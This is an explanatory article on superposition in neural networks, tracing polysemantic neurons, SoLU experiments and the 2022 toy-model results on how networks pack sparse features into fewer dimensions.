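# Superposition in neural networks: how toy-model experiments shaped the concept of a feature

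## Neurons, features and the problem of polysemantic neurons

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has internal dimensions. It does this by giving those properties overlapping directions, which causes small errors. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI took up the idea in 2020 to explain why some units in image-recognition networks respond to several unrelated things. In September 2022, a team at Anthropic, another AI company, defined superposition more exactly and produced it in very small "toy" networks. The idea has since shaped what researchers mean by a "feature", the word for a property of the input that a network represents.

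### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network does arithmetic on lists of numbers in a series of steps called layers. An image enters as a list of pixel values, and a text enters as lists that represent its words or pieces of words (tokens). Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called its activations, which depend on the input. It computes them using weights, or parameters, which are learned during training and then stay the same for every input.

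A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer, a layer between input and output. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When the output is well above zero, people say the neuron fires.

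The activations of a layer with three neurons, such as (0, 2.1, 0.4), can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The space of all such points is the layer's activation space. Each neuron is one axis of this space, so the space has three dimensions here and thousands in a large language model. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons, such as half of the first plus twice the third. A single neuron is also a direction, with every weight but one set to zero.

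Modern language models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described as a series of layers attached to a running vector called the residual stream. Each token's stream begins as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, work on each token separately. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, which is multiplication by a matrix of weights, and adds its result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the earlier layers. It has few dimensions for the amount of information it has to carry. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through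 a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

Whether single axes deserve attention depends on the architecture. Since only linear maps touch the residual stream, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to undo the rotation, and obtain a model with identical behaviour and quite different coordinates. The stream thus has no privileged basis: nothing in the design makes its axes a better place to look than any other directions. (In trained models the axes turn out to be somewhat special all the same, an effect that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally traced to Adam, a widely used training algorithm.)

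Inside an MLP layer the situation is different, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the same point is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes are therefore a privileged basis, so there is some reason to expect training to align useful properties with them, but this isn't guaranteed.

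### Why interpretability needs a unit

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) extends this comparison, matching parameters to the program's instructions and activations to its memory. A reader cannot understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y hold. A reverse engineer starts without variable names and may not even know where in memory one variable ends and the next begins.

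Such a division is needed because the volume of activation space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can survey it point by point. If the space breaks up into N parts that a person can understand separately, there are only N parts to study. Olah considered this division more important than modular design, which many people take to be the key to understanding networks. He argued that a program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but one whose memory has no coherent variables "seems terrifying".

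Neurons were the obvious candidates for the parts, and in image models they had often proved interpretable. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. They found neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation and gave seven lines of evidence for this interpretation. For example, they drew synthetic curves and checked that the neurons fired only near the expected angle. They also traced the weights that build the detectors out of simpler line detectors, and they set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got something that behaved much like the learned one. From such cases they proposed, as an openly speculative claim, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, often to single neurons.

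### The cat and car neuron

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature. The best-known is unit 55 in a late-middle layer of InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It had already appeared in *Feature Visualization* (2017), which describes a technique of the same name. The technique starts from an image of random noise and alters it step by step to increase a chosen neuron's activation. An extra term in the objective makes a batch of these images differ from one another, which shows the range of things that excite the neuron. For one neuron, the images showed many kinds of balls, while for unit 55 they showed cats, foxes and cars.

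Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, by analogy with words that have several meanings. They considered whether a subtle quality shared by cats and cars might explain why one neuron responded to both, but rejected the idea because the optimised images contained recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

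Studying other directions instead of neurons was also difficult. *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions often seemed interpretable too, though at a lower rate than neurons, and that researchers had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

*Zoom In* uses a single circuit, meaning a set of features and the weights that connect them, to explain why a network would mix cats with cars in one neuron. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which fires when windows are at the top of its field of view and wheels are at the bottom. Olah and colleagues expected another clean car detector in the next layer. Instead, they found the car feature spread over a number of neurons that mostly seemed to detect other things, particularly dogs. They called this superposition. They argued that a network that had never learned to tell cars from dogs might produce mixed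 neurons by accident, but this one had formed a pure car neuron and then mixed the car feature with others. The likely benefit was that the network saved a neuron, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same image.

A made-up layer of four neurons, A to D, shows how that could work. Each property switches on a different pair of neurons, and there are six pairs, so the layer can represent six properties. A later neuron can detect the property that uses A and B by computing ReLU(A + B − 1), which is 1 when both are on and 0 when any other single property is present, since every other pair includes at most one of the two. The scheme fails when properties occur together. If the AC and BD properties are both present, all four neurons are on and the AB detector gives a false alarm. Real layers have far more room, because although a space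 of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

The car circuit was suggestive but thin evidence. It was one circuit in one model, nobody had an independent list of the features InceptionV1 used, and the explanation that the model was saving neurons was a conjecture (the essay uses the word "presumably"). Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, has since changed his mind, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that he and others had misread the canonical examples.

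### Word vectors as sums of senses

A separate line of work, older than the car circuit, had already used the word "superposition" and had rather better evidence for it. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word on the basis of the words that tend to occur near it. A word such as "tie" gets a single vector although it can mean a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening. They proposed that the vector is a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had:

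v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie₁) + α₂ v(tie₂) + α₃ v(tie₃) + …

They also derived the weights from a model of text in which each short passage has a hidden topic vector, and a word is more probable the better its own vector aligns with the topic vector. Under that model, the weight of a sense equals its share of the word's occurrences. If a word is used 60% of the time in one sense and 40% in another, its vector is 0.6 times the first sense vector plus 0.4 times the second.

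To test this, they picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either with one invented word, and trained a vector for it. They already had vectors for the original words, so they knew the invented word's true "senses". With ten or a thousand such pairs, and embeddings from the standard method GloVe, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned vectors was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 30,000 pairs, when invented words made up about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77. The fit was far from exact (the relative squared error was about 0.3 even in the easy cases), but two unrelated vectors in a 300-dimensional space would have a similarity close to zero.

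Recovering the parts from the sum is harder, because a vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, a method with roots in neuroscience, which looks for a shared set of directions such that every word vector is approximately a sum of only a few of them. They used about 2,000 directions, with at most five per word. The five for "tie" corresponded to clothing, sports seasons, goalless scorelines, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last was a mistake of a kind that was common in the method's final selection for a word. In a test of identifying a word's true senses from a list of 20, the method found 75% of them and 65% of its selections were correct, about as good as the results of non-native English speakers who took the same test.

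With two thousand directions in 300 dimensions, there are already more directions than dimensions, as in superposition, and sparse coding returned years later as the main tool for finding features in language models. But a word's vector always contains all the word's senses at once, as a sort of average over the corpus, whereas the shared neurons in the car circuit represent dog on one image and car on another. Evidence that embeddings average over senses makes this second kind of sharing more plausible but does not establish it. The evidence also has no direct bearing on polysemantic neurons, because word embeddings have no privileged basis and therefore no neurons.

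### Softmax linear units

By 2022 attention had shifted to language models, where polysemantic neurons seemed more common than in image models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to design the problem away. They replaced the nonlinear function in a transformer's MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting by far the largest shares. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its share lets strongly active neurons suppress weak ones. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This preserves features that sit on one neuron and weakens those spread over many.

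On its own, the change made neurons look much more interpretable but reduced the models' performance to about that of ordinary models 30–50% smaller. This would be expected if spreading features over neurons is useful to the network. Elhage and colleagues then restored the lost performance by following SoLU with a layer normalisation, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size. They used this version for the main experiment.

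The researchers trained five pairs of models, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), each pair with and without SoLU, and drew 60 neurons at random from every model. Evaluators, who included some of the researchers, did not know which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two reading some 20 snippets of text that made the neuron fire strongly, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single hypothesis covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. In the models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons marked interpretable was about 35% without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer models it rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers did not know why; larger models may represent subtler things that a two-minute look would miss. A 16-layer control with the SoLU models' extra normalisation but without SoLU scored roughly halfway between the two, so SoLU accounts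 for only part of the gain.

The normalisation that restored performance created a new problem because it enlarges small vectors, including those that SoLU had just made small by squeezing a spread-out feature. Such features could therefore pass through at low activation and regain their strength afterwards. One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples from before and after the normalisation. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the two words after normalisation than before it. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which set each example came from. Still, it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to see and others harder, and that anyone who inspected only the tidy neurons would be overconfident. The team later added a caveat to the 35-to-60 figure, that a neuron's strong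 activations are poor evidence of what it does the rest of the time, particularly after optimising for clean strong activations.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that people in the field treated the superposition hypothesis as the default mainly because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives, with "little evidence" behind it. They rated their own result as moderate and circumstantial support. Even that may be a little generous, because fixing an ordinary training problem would also have restored the performance. They had first added the normalisation because they suspected that SoLU was disrupting the scale of the activations and making training harder.

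### From a worry to a concept

In the summer of 2022, polysemantic neurons were a real phenomenon and superposition was the favoured explanation, but nobody could yet pin it down, partly because its definition varied. *Zoom In* used the term for a circuit spreading a feature across many neurons, while the SoLU work used it for a layer having more features than neurons. A layer can meet the first definition without meeting the second. If a layer has two neurons and two features, each lying at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons are polysemantic, but a suitable rotation would give each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do this when there are more features than neurons. Telling the two situations apart requires counting features, but the glossary of *Zoom In* defined a feature as any scalar function of the input, which makes "cat or car" as good a feature as "cat". Olah objected to this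 in 2022 and offered other definitions without settling on one.

Researchers also had no measure of how many features share a layer. A person can score how readable a neuron looks after two minutes, but that score doesn't count features. It was also unclear how rarely two features, such as cars and dogs, must appear together before sharing a neuron helps the network, and which features should have a neuron to themselves. Nor had anyone demonstrated this sharing in a network whose true features were known. As late as September 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) were not aware of any unambiguous demonstration, which is why they built their toy models.

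Olah and colleagues had compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, whose members do not agree on what they are studying or how to judge results. In such a field, a suggestive word can circulate for years without anyone being able to say that it is wrong. Four tests help to tell when the word has become a working concept. First, two people who understand the definition and have enough information about a layer should agree on whether superposition is present, including in the 45-degree example. Second, superposition should be measurable, so that one layer can have more of it than another. Third, the concept should lead to predictions that can fail, for instance that superposition disappears when features often occur together. Fourth, someone who accepts the concept should know what to do next with a real network. The hypothesis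 already had a practical consequence of this kind in 2022. If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, no choice of axes will separate them all, so researchers should look for a larger set of overlapping directions instead of the right rotation.

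## Superposition defined and demonstrated in a toy model

Because no list of true features was available, Elhage and colleagues defined the features themselves in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated artificial inputs in which each number was one feature, and trained very small networks to pass those inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. They could then check whether the trained weights kept each feature, dropped it, or stored it in a direction that overlapped with those of other features.

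### The network and its task

An input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the rest. An inactive feature has the value 0, and an active one takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A small p makes the features sparse. The network compresses x into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

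h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b holds one learned bias per feature. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden space. If only features 2 and 5 are active, the hidden vector is h = x₂W₂ + x₅W₅. The design therefore assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space and combine them by addition.

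To restore feature i, the network measures how far h points along Wᵢ. This also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with Wᵢ, in proportion to the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ. For directions of length 1, the dot product is 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The resulting error is called interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, in which each feature has a weight Iᵢ for its importance:

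L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This set-up assumes that real-world features are sparse, outnumber the model's dimensions, and vary in importance. Elhage and colleagues argued for these assumptions from examples (most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King), but the experiment does not test them.

They also formally defined a layer as exhibiting superposition if the matrix WᵀW, whose entries are the dot products between feature directions, has no inverse. By this definition, the layer in the 45-degree example is not in superposition, because its WᵀW is the identity matrix, which has an inverse. Read literally, the definition is too broad, because a network that keeps five features at right angles and ignores fifteen others also has a WᵀW without an inverse. The definition gives the intended answer only when applied to the features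 that a network represents, meaning those whose Wᵢ has a length near 1 and not near 0.

### Why a linear network gains nothing from overlap

Without the ReLU, the output is just WᵀWx + b. For this linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result about how such networks learn, which assumes bell-curve inputs, and obtained a loss proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

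where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ. The first sum is what the network loses by failing to represent features, and they called the possible saving "feature benefit". The second sum is interference. It looks as if a little interference might sometimes be a fair price for an extra feature, but in a linear network it never is.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short proof that a linear network with m hidden dimensions can do no better by overlapping features than by giving m of them a dimension each, if the features are equally important and average out to zero. The network's improvement over one that always outputs zero is proportional to the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions. At most m of these eigenvalues are nonzero, and each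 contributes at most 1, so the sum is at most m. The network reaches this maximum when m features each have their own dimension.

A linear network does the same thing as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions in which data vary most. With 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before, and five hidden dimensions, it kept only the five most important features.

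The ReLU matters because it treats positive and negative interference differently. Suppose that only feature i is active, with value 1. The output for some other feature j should be 0, and the network computes ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ). If the overlap is negative, the ReLU turns it into 0, which is the right answer. On inputs like this the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

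so negative interference costs nothing. A slightly negative bias can cancel small positive interference too, at the price of weakening the true signal a little. When features are sparse enough, most inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and interference does damage mainly on the few that contain several.

### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off can be calculated in the smallest case, which has two equally important features and one hidden dimension, so W consists of two numbers. An active feature's value averages 1/2 and its square averages 1/3. Each feature is active with probability p, so the averages over all inputs are p/2 and p/3.

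One option is to drop feature 2 by setting W = [1, 0]. Feature 1 then passes through perfectly. The output for feature 2 can only be a constant, and the best constant is the feature's average, p/2, which the bias can supply. The expected squared error is the variance of feature 2:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to store the features as opposites, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the input is (0.8, 0), then h = 0.8 and the outputs are (0.8, 0), which is exactly right. If the input is (0, 0.8), then h = −0.8 and the outputs are (0, 0.8), also right. Errors arise only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². For the input (0.8, 0.3), h is 0.5 and the outputs are (0.5, 0), so each output is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of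 two random values between 0 and 1 averages

∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

and since both outputs have this error, the expected cost is p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3.

Storing opposites is better when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4. Dividing by p gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, dropping a feature gives an error of about 0.031 and storing opposites about 0.003, roughly a ninth as much. The advantage grows as p falls because a pair of opposites causes an error only when both features are active, which has probability p², while a dropped feature causes one whenever it is active, which has probability p.

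Without the ReLU, the same opposite weights would give the outputs x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so each feature would interfere with the other's output whenever it was active. Even with the best biases, the loss would be 2(p/3 − p²/4), twice the loss from dropping one feature. Shrinking both weights to magnitude 1/√2 reduces the loss to that of dropping one feature, which is the lowest possible without the ReLU.

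The threshold of 4/7 applies only to these inputs and these two fixed arrangements. A trained network can get an error slightly below p²/3 by making the weights a little larger. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same case with features that are either on or off. The error is then 2p² for storing the features as opposites and p − p² for dropping one, which moves the threshold to 1/3. They also point out that the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, whereas the share explained by the ReLU readout approaches 100% as p shrinks. A linear probe could therefore score poorly on a feature that the network itself reads almost perfectly.

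The gain can be much greater in larger networks. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner studied a close variant of the toy model that allows negative inputs and replaces the ReLU with a power function, such as the cube. Let m be the number of hidden dimensions and p the probability that a feature is active. Any linear network, and any network without overlapping directions, achieves an improvement of at most order pm. With the cube, the improvement is of order pm³ if there are enough features and each is active on fewer than about one input in m³. For ten hidden dimensions, this raises the information captured from about ten features' worth to about a thousand, although the theorem leaves the constant factors open.

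### Sharp boundaries

To see what training does in the smallest case, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of feature 2 from a tenth to ten times that of feature 1, and p from 1 to 0.01. They trained ten networks for each combination. The results form a map with three regions, which they called a phase diagram. In one region the network ignores feature 2, in another it stores feature 2 as the opposite of feature 1, and in the third it gives feature 2 the whole dimension.

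The calculation above predicts the shape of this map. If feature 2 has importance r ≤ 1, the expected loss is (1 + r)p²/6 when the two features are stored as opposites and r(p/3 − p²/4) when feature 2 is dropped. Storing both is therefore better when p < 4r/(2 + 5r). This threshold is 4/7 again for r = 1, but only 0.16 for r = 0.1. A feature of little importance must be much rarer before the benefit of storing it exceeds the harm from its interference with a more important one.

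At the boundary the two loss curves cross, so the best weights jump directly from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change, meaning a sudden change rather than the stricter notion physicists use for very large systems. They saw some hope for interpretability in this, because if superposition ends at a sharp boundary, it is completely absent under some conditions. In the toy networks they could remove it by penalising the size of the hidden activations, although this increased the loss.

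Their theory compared only three arrangements of the weights, which turned out to be too few. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case exactly for a network without biases. He found another arrangement, in which both weights are about 1/√2 and both outputs are the average of the two features. It appears when both features are common and important. For equally important features, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and always outputting that feature's average value. It therefore wins only because a network without a bias cannot output that value. McGrath also found that one of the transitions was gradual, not sudden. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, reported that the map looked quite different with other activation functions. The trade-off behind the three regions is probably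 general, but the exact boundaries depend on the details of the network.

People at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results from a description in an early draft, without the original code. In the network with 20 features and five dimensions, dense inputs gave the same result as in the linear network, with the top five features at right angles. As the inputs became sparser, less important features began to share dimensions by pointing in opposite directions, while the most important ones kept their own. At very low p, every feature shared dimensions with others. A network four times the size behaved in much the same way.

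### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, only the arrangement of their directions remains to be determined. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 such features and 30 hidden dimensions. The number of dimensions per represented feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, because the networks represented features in pairs with opposite directions. The researchers had expected the number to fall smoothly as the features became sparser.

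To look at single features, they defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator shows how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator how many features share its direction. A feature with a direction to itself has Dᵢ = 1. In a pair of opposites each has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each feature has an overlap of −1/2 with the two others, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The values in the trained networks clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a geometric shape:

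| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 2/3 |
| Pair of opposites | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | positive and negative | 3/8 |

In the tetrahedron, the triangle and the pair, all overlaps are negative, so the ReLU removes all the interference when only one feature is active. But Shi and colleagues note that if all three features of a triangle are equally active, their directions add to zero, and no decoder can tell this input from one with no active features. The pentagon and the antiprism fit more features into each dimension, but some of their overlaps are positive, and the network must use negative biases to suppress the resulting interference.

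A layer of 30 dimensions contains many of these small shapes at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes do not interfere. Each Dᵢ in the table equals the number of dimensions in the feature's shape divided by the number of features in that shape. In well-packed networks, the values added up to the number of hidden dimensions. This is the maximum possible total, because Shi and colleagues show that Dᵢ is the same quantity as the "capacity" in a parallel study from Redwood, and the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Dᵢ can therefore measure how a layer divides its space among features, provided that the feature directions are known.

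The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another would spread out on a sphere. If the represented features all have length 1 and the biases are zero, minimising interference is a packing problem of this kind. Chen, Lau and colleagues derived a formula for the toy model's loss in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). They found that, with two hidden dimensions, regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. Training can therefore settle at a polygon even if it is not the best solution.

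Real features differ in importance and frequency, so Elhage and colleagues next tested the effect of uneven frequency. They started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and changed how often one of them occurred. The other four directions moved away from it when it became more frequent and closer when it became rarer. When it was about two and a half times rarer than the others, the pentagon changed to two pairs of opposite directions, and the network no longer represented the rare feature. Training often got stuck in the wrong arrangement, so the team had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

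Sudden changes also occurred during training. In a network whose features all ended up in pairs, the dimensionality of individual features jumped between values, and the loss dropped at each jump. The team suspected that the smooth learning curves of large models might consist of many small jumps like these, but the toy experiments give no direct evidence for that.

### Features that occur together

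Experiments with the toy model also tested the idea behind the car circuit, that features can share space if they rarely occur together. These experiments changed only how often features occurred together. In some, the features in a set were always active together, like the fur, ears and eyes of an animal. In others, only one feature in a set could be active at a time.

With two hidden dimensions and two pairs of features, the results matched the idea's predictions. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions, so they did not interfere. With three pairs of co-occurring features, which were too many for this arrangement, the features in each pair took neighbouring directions, so each made the other look stronger instead of cancelling it.

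In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten co-occurring features, the features within each set had nearly perpendicular directions, and all the overlap was between the sets. A layer can therefore have a lot of superposition overall but almost none among the features active on a given input. This result also corrects the simpler prediction that superposition disappears when features often occur together, because those features can still overlap with features from other contexts.

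Co-occurring features can also merge. The team trained a network with two dimensions on three pairs of co-occurring features and varied p. When p was below about 0.05, each of the six features had its own direction, and the directions formed a hexagon. As p rose, the pairs collapsed one after another, each into a single direction that represented the sum of its two features. All three pairs had collapsed by the time p reached about 0.25, and at still higher values the solution approached ordinary PCA. Someone who examined the directions of a fully collapsed network without knowing how the data were made would count three features instead of six.

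In later work, Shi and colleagues describe models in which correlated features help to reconstruct one another, so their overlap is helpful as well as harmful. Training these models produces clusters and rings of directions, which resemble the structures researchers have found in language models more closely than separate pentagons do.

### Polysemantic neurons in a toy network

None of these networks contains a polysemantic neuron, since their hidden layer is linear and, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis. To connect superposition with the problem that had started the discussion, Elhage and colleagues put a second ReLU on the hidden layer, which turns its units into neurons:

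h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

For each level of sparsity, they trained a thousand networks with ten features and five neurons and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were active on at least half of the inputs (p ≥ 0.5), each neuron represented a single feature and the other five features were not represented. With p between about 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features had a neuron each, and three more shared the remaining two neurons. With p at 0.04 or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so training had produced a slightly larger version of the made-up scheme of six properties on four neurons, without being given it.

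Clean and polysemantic neurons can thus exist in the same layer, as they do in real networks, and which kind appears depends on how common and how important the features are. But the set-up is artificial in that the hidden ReLU only gets in the way of copying inputs to outputs. When Elhage and colleagues allowed biases in the hidden layer, training made the biases so large that the ReLU never set anything to zero. They therefore turned to a task that needs the ReLU, computing absolute values, and saw the same shift from clean to polysemantic neurons.

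### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network produce a wrong output. Superposition is one possible explanation for why this works. When features share dimensions, small changes in many unrelated features can add up to a false reading of another feature, which would not happen if that feature had a dimension to itself.

To measure how vulnerable the networks were to attack, the team allowed changes of up to 10% of the average size of an input. The usual method of finding attacks, following the slope of the loss, worked badly because in very sparse networks the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time and the slope vanishes, so the team calculated the most damaging changes directly from WᵀW. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability more than tripled, rising almost exactly in step with the number of features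 per dimension.

This close match is less surprising given that overlap and vulnerability are nearly the same quantity in this toy model. An input change of size ε can shift the output for feature i by at most ε times the length of row i of WᵀW while the ReLU is on. If Wᵢ has length 1, the square of that row's length is 1/Dᵢ. The largest squared error an attacker can cause is therefore ε²/Dᵢ, which is twice as large for a feature with half a dimension as for one with a full dimension, and three times as large for a feature with a third.

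The team was hesitant to say that real adversarial examples have the same cause, because good explanations exist that do not involve superposition. They also tested the reverse by training networks to resist attacks. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% of the size of the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varies superposition by varying sparsity, as the original experiment did. It reports that superposition and robustness each control the other.

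### What was new compared with compressed sensing

Mathematicians working on compressed sensing had known for years that one can recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements if most of the numbers are zero. If at most k of n numbers are nonzero, a number of measurements proportional to k log(n/k) is enough, given suitable measurements and an algorithm that searches for the sparsest list consistent with them. The idea that a small layer could hold many sparse features was therefore not new.

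Compressed sensing theory did not establish whether a neural network would do something similar. Its recovery algorithms solve a separate optimisation problem for each input, while a network layer has only one multiplication by a fixed matrix and one simple nonlinear function. The toy model showed that this weaker decoder is enough for useful, though imperfect, recovery, and that ordinary training finds a suitable arrangement of directions. Compressed sensing also usually takes the measurements as given and aims to recover the whole list of values. In the toy model, the network learns what to measure and may drop some features to represent others better. The question of which features get their own dimension, which share one and which are lost arises only because of this choice, and the phase diagram shows the results.

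How often features are active limits how many a layer can hold in superposition. If each feature is active with a fixed probability p, adding features means more of them are active at once, so a layer cannot hold as many features as it has nearly perpendicular directions, whose number grows exponentially with its width. Elhage and colleagues used a compressed-sensing bound to show that, for accurate recovery, the number of features per dimension can be at most of the order of 1/(p log(1/p)). Ignoring an unknown constant factor, this is about 22 for p = 0.01 and about 145 for p = 0.001. The capacity of a layer therefore grows only in proportion to its width, but it can still be very large when features are rare.

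### Which results the authors expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons and perhaps the link to adversarial examples. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and the jumps during training, and wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true". Their doubts about the geometry now look justified. According to Shi and colleagues, the closely related Redwood model, which uses a different loss, tends to put features into one large shared block instead of many small shapes. Two of the original team, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, also noticed that the shapes became less clean when the model had fewer features to represent.

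The researchers supported the toy-model results they trusted with observations from real networks. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth, and deeper layers detect more specific and therefore rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic, and that layer may have to distinguish very rare cases, such as the word "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The toy model predicts both patterns if rarity drives superposition. However, the researchers knew of these patterns before they built the model, and nobody had measured how rare the features in those layers are.

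## Storing, computing and other meanings of superposition

The 2022 toy model stores numbers in a narrow layer and reads them out again. A working network also has to compute new features from stored ones, using weights that connect layers holding more features than they have dimensions. When researchers extended the toy model to include this computation, they came to distinguish several meanings of superposition, each with its own limits and evidence.

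### Storage and the choice of decoder

Even definitions that concern only storage differ. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, count any linear map from n features to fewer than n dimensions as superposition. Their definition includes a layer that puts three features on the same direction, W = [1, 1, 1], even though no one could tell from a hidden value of 0.7 which feature was active. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance.

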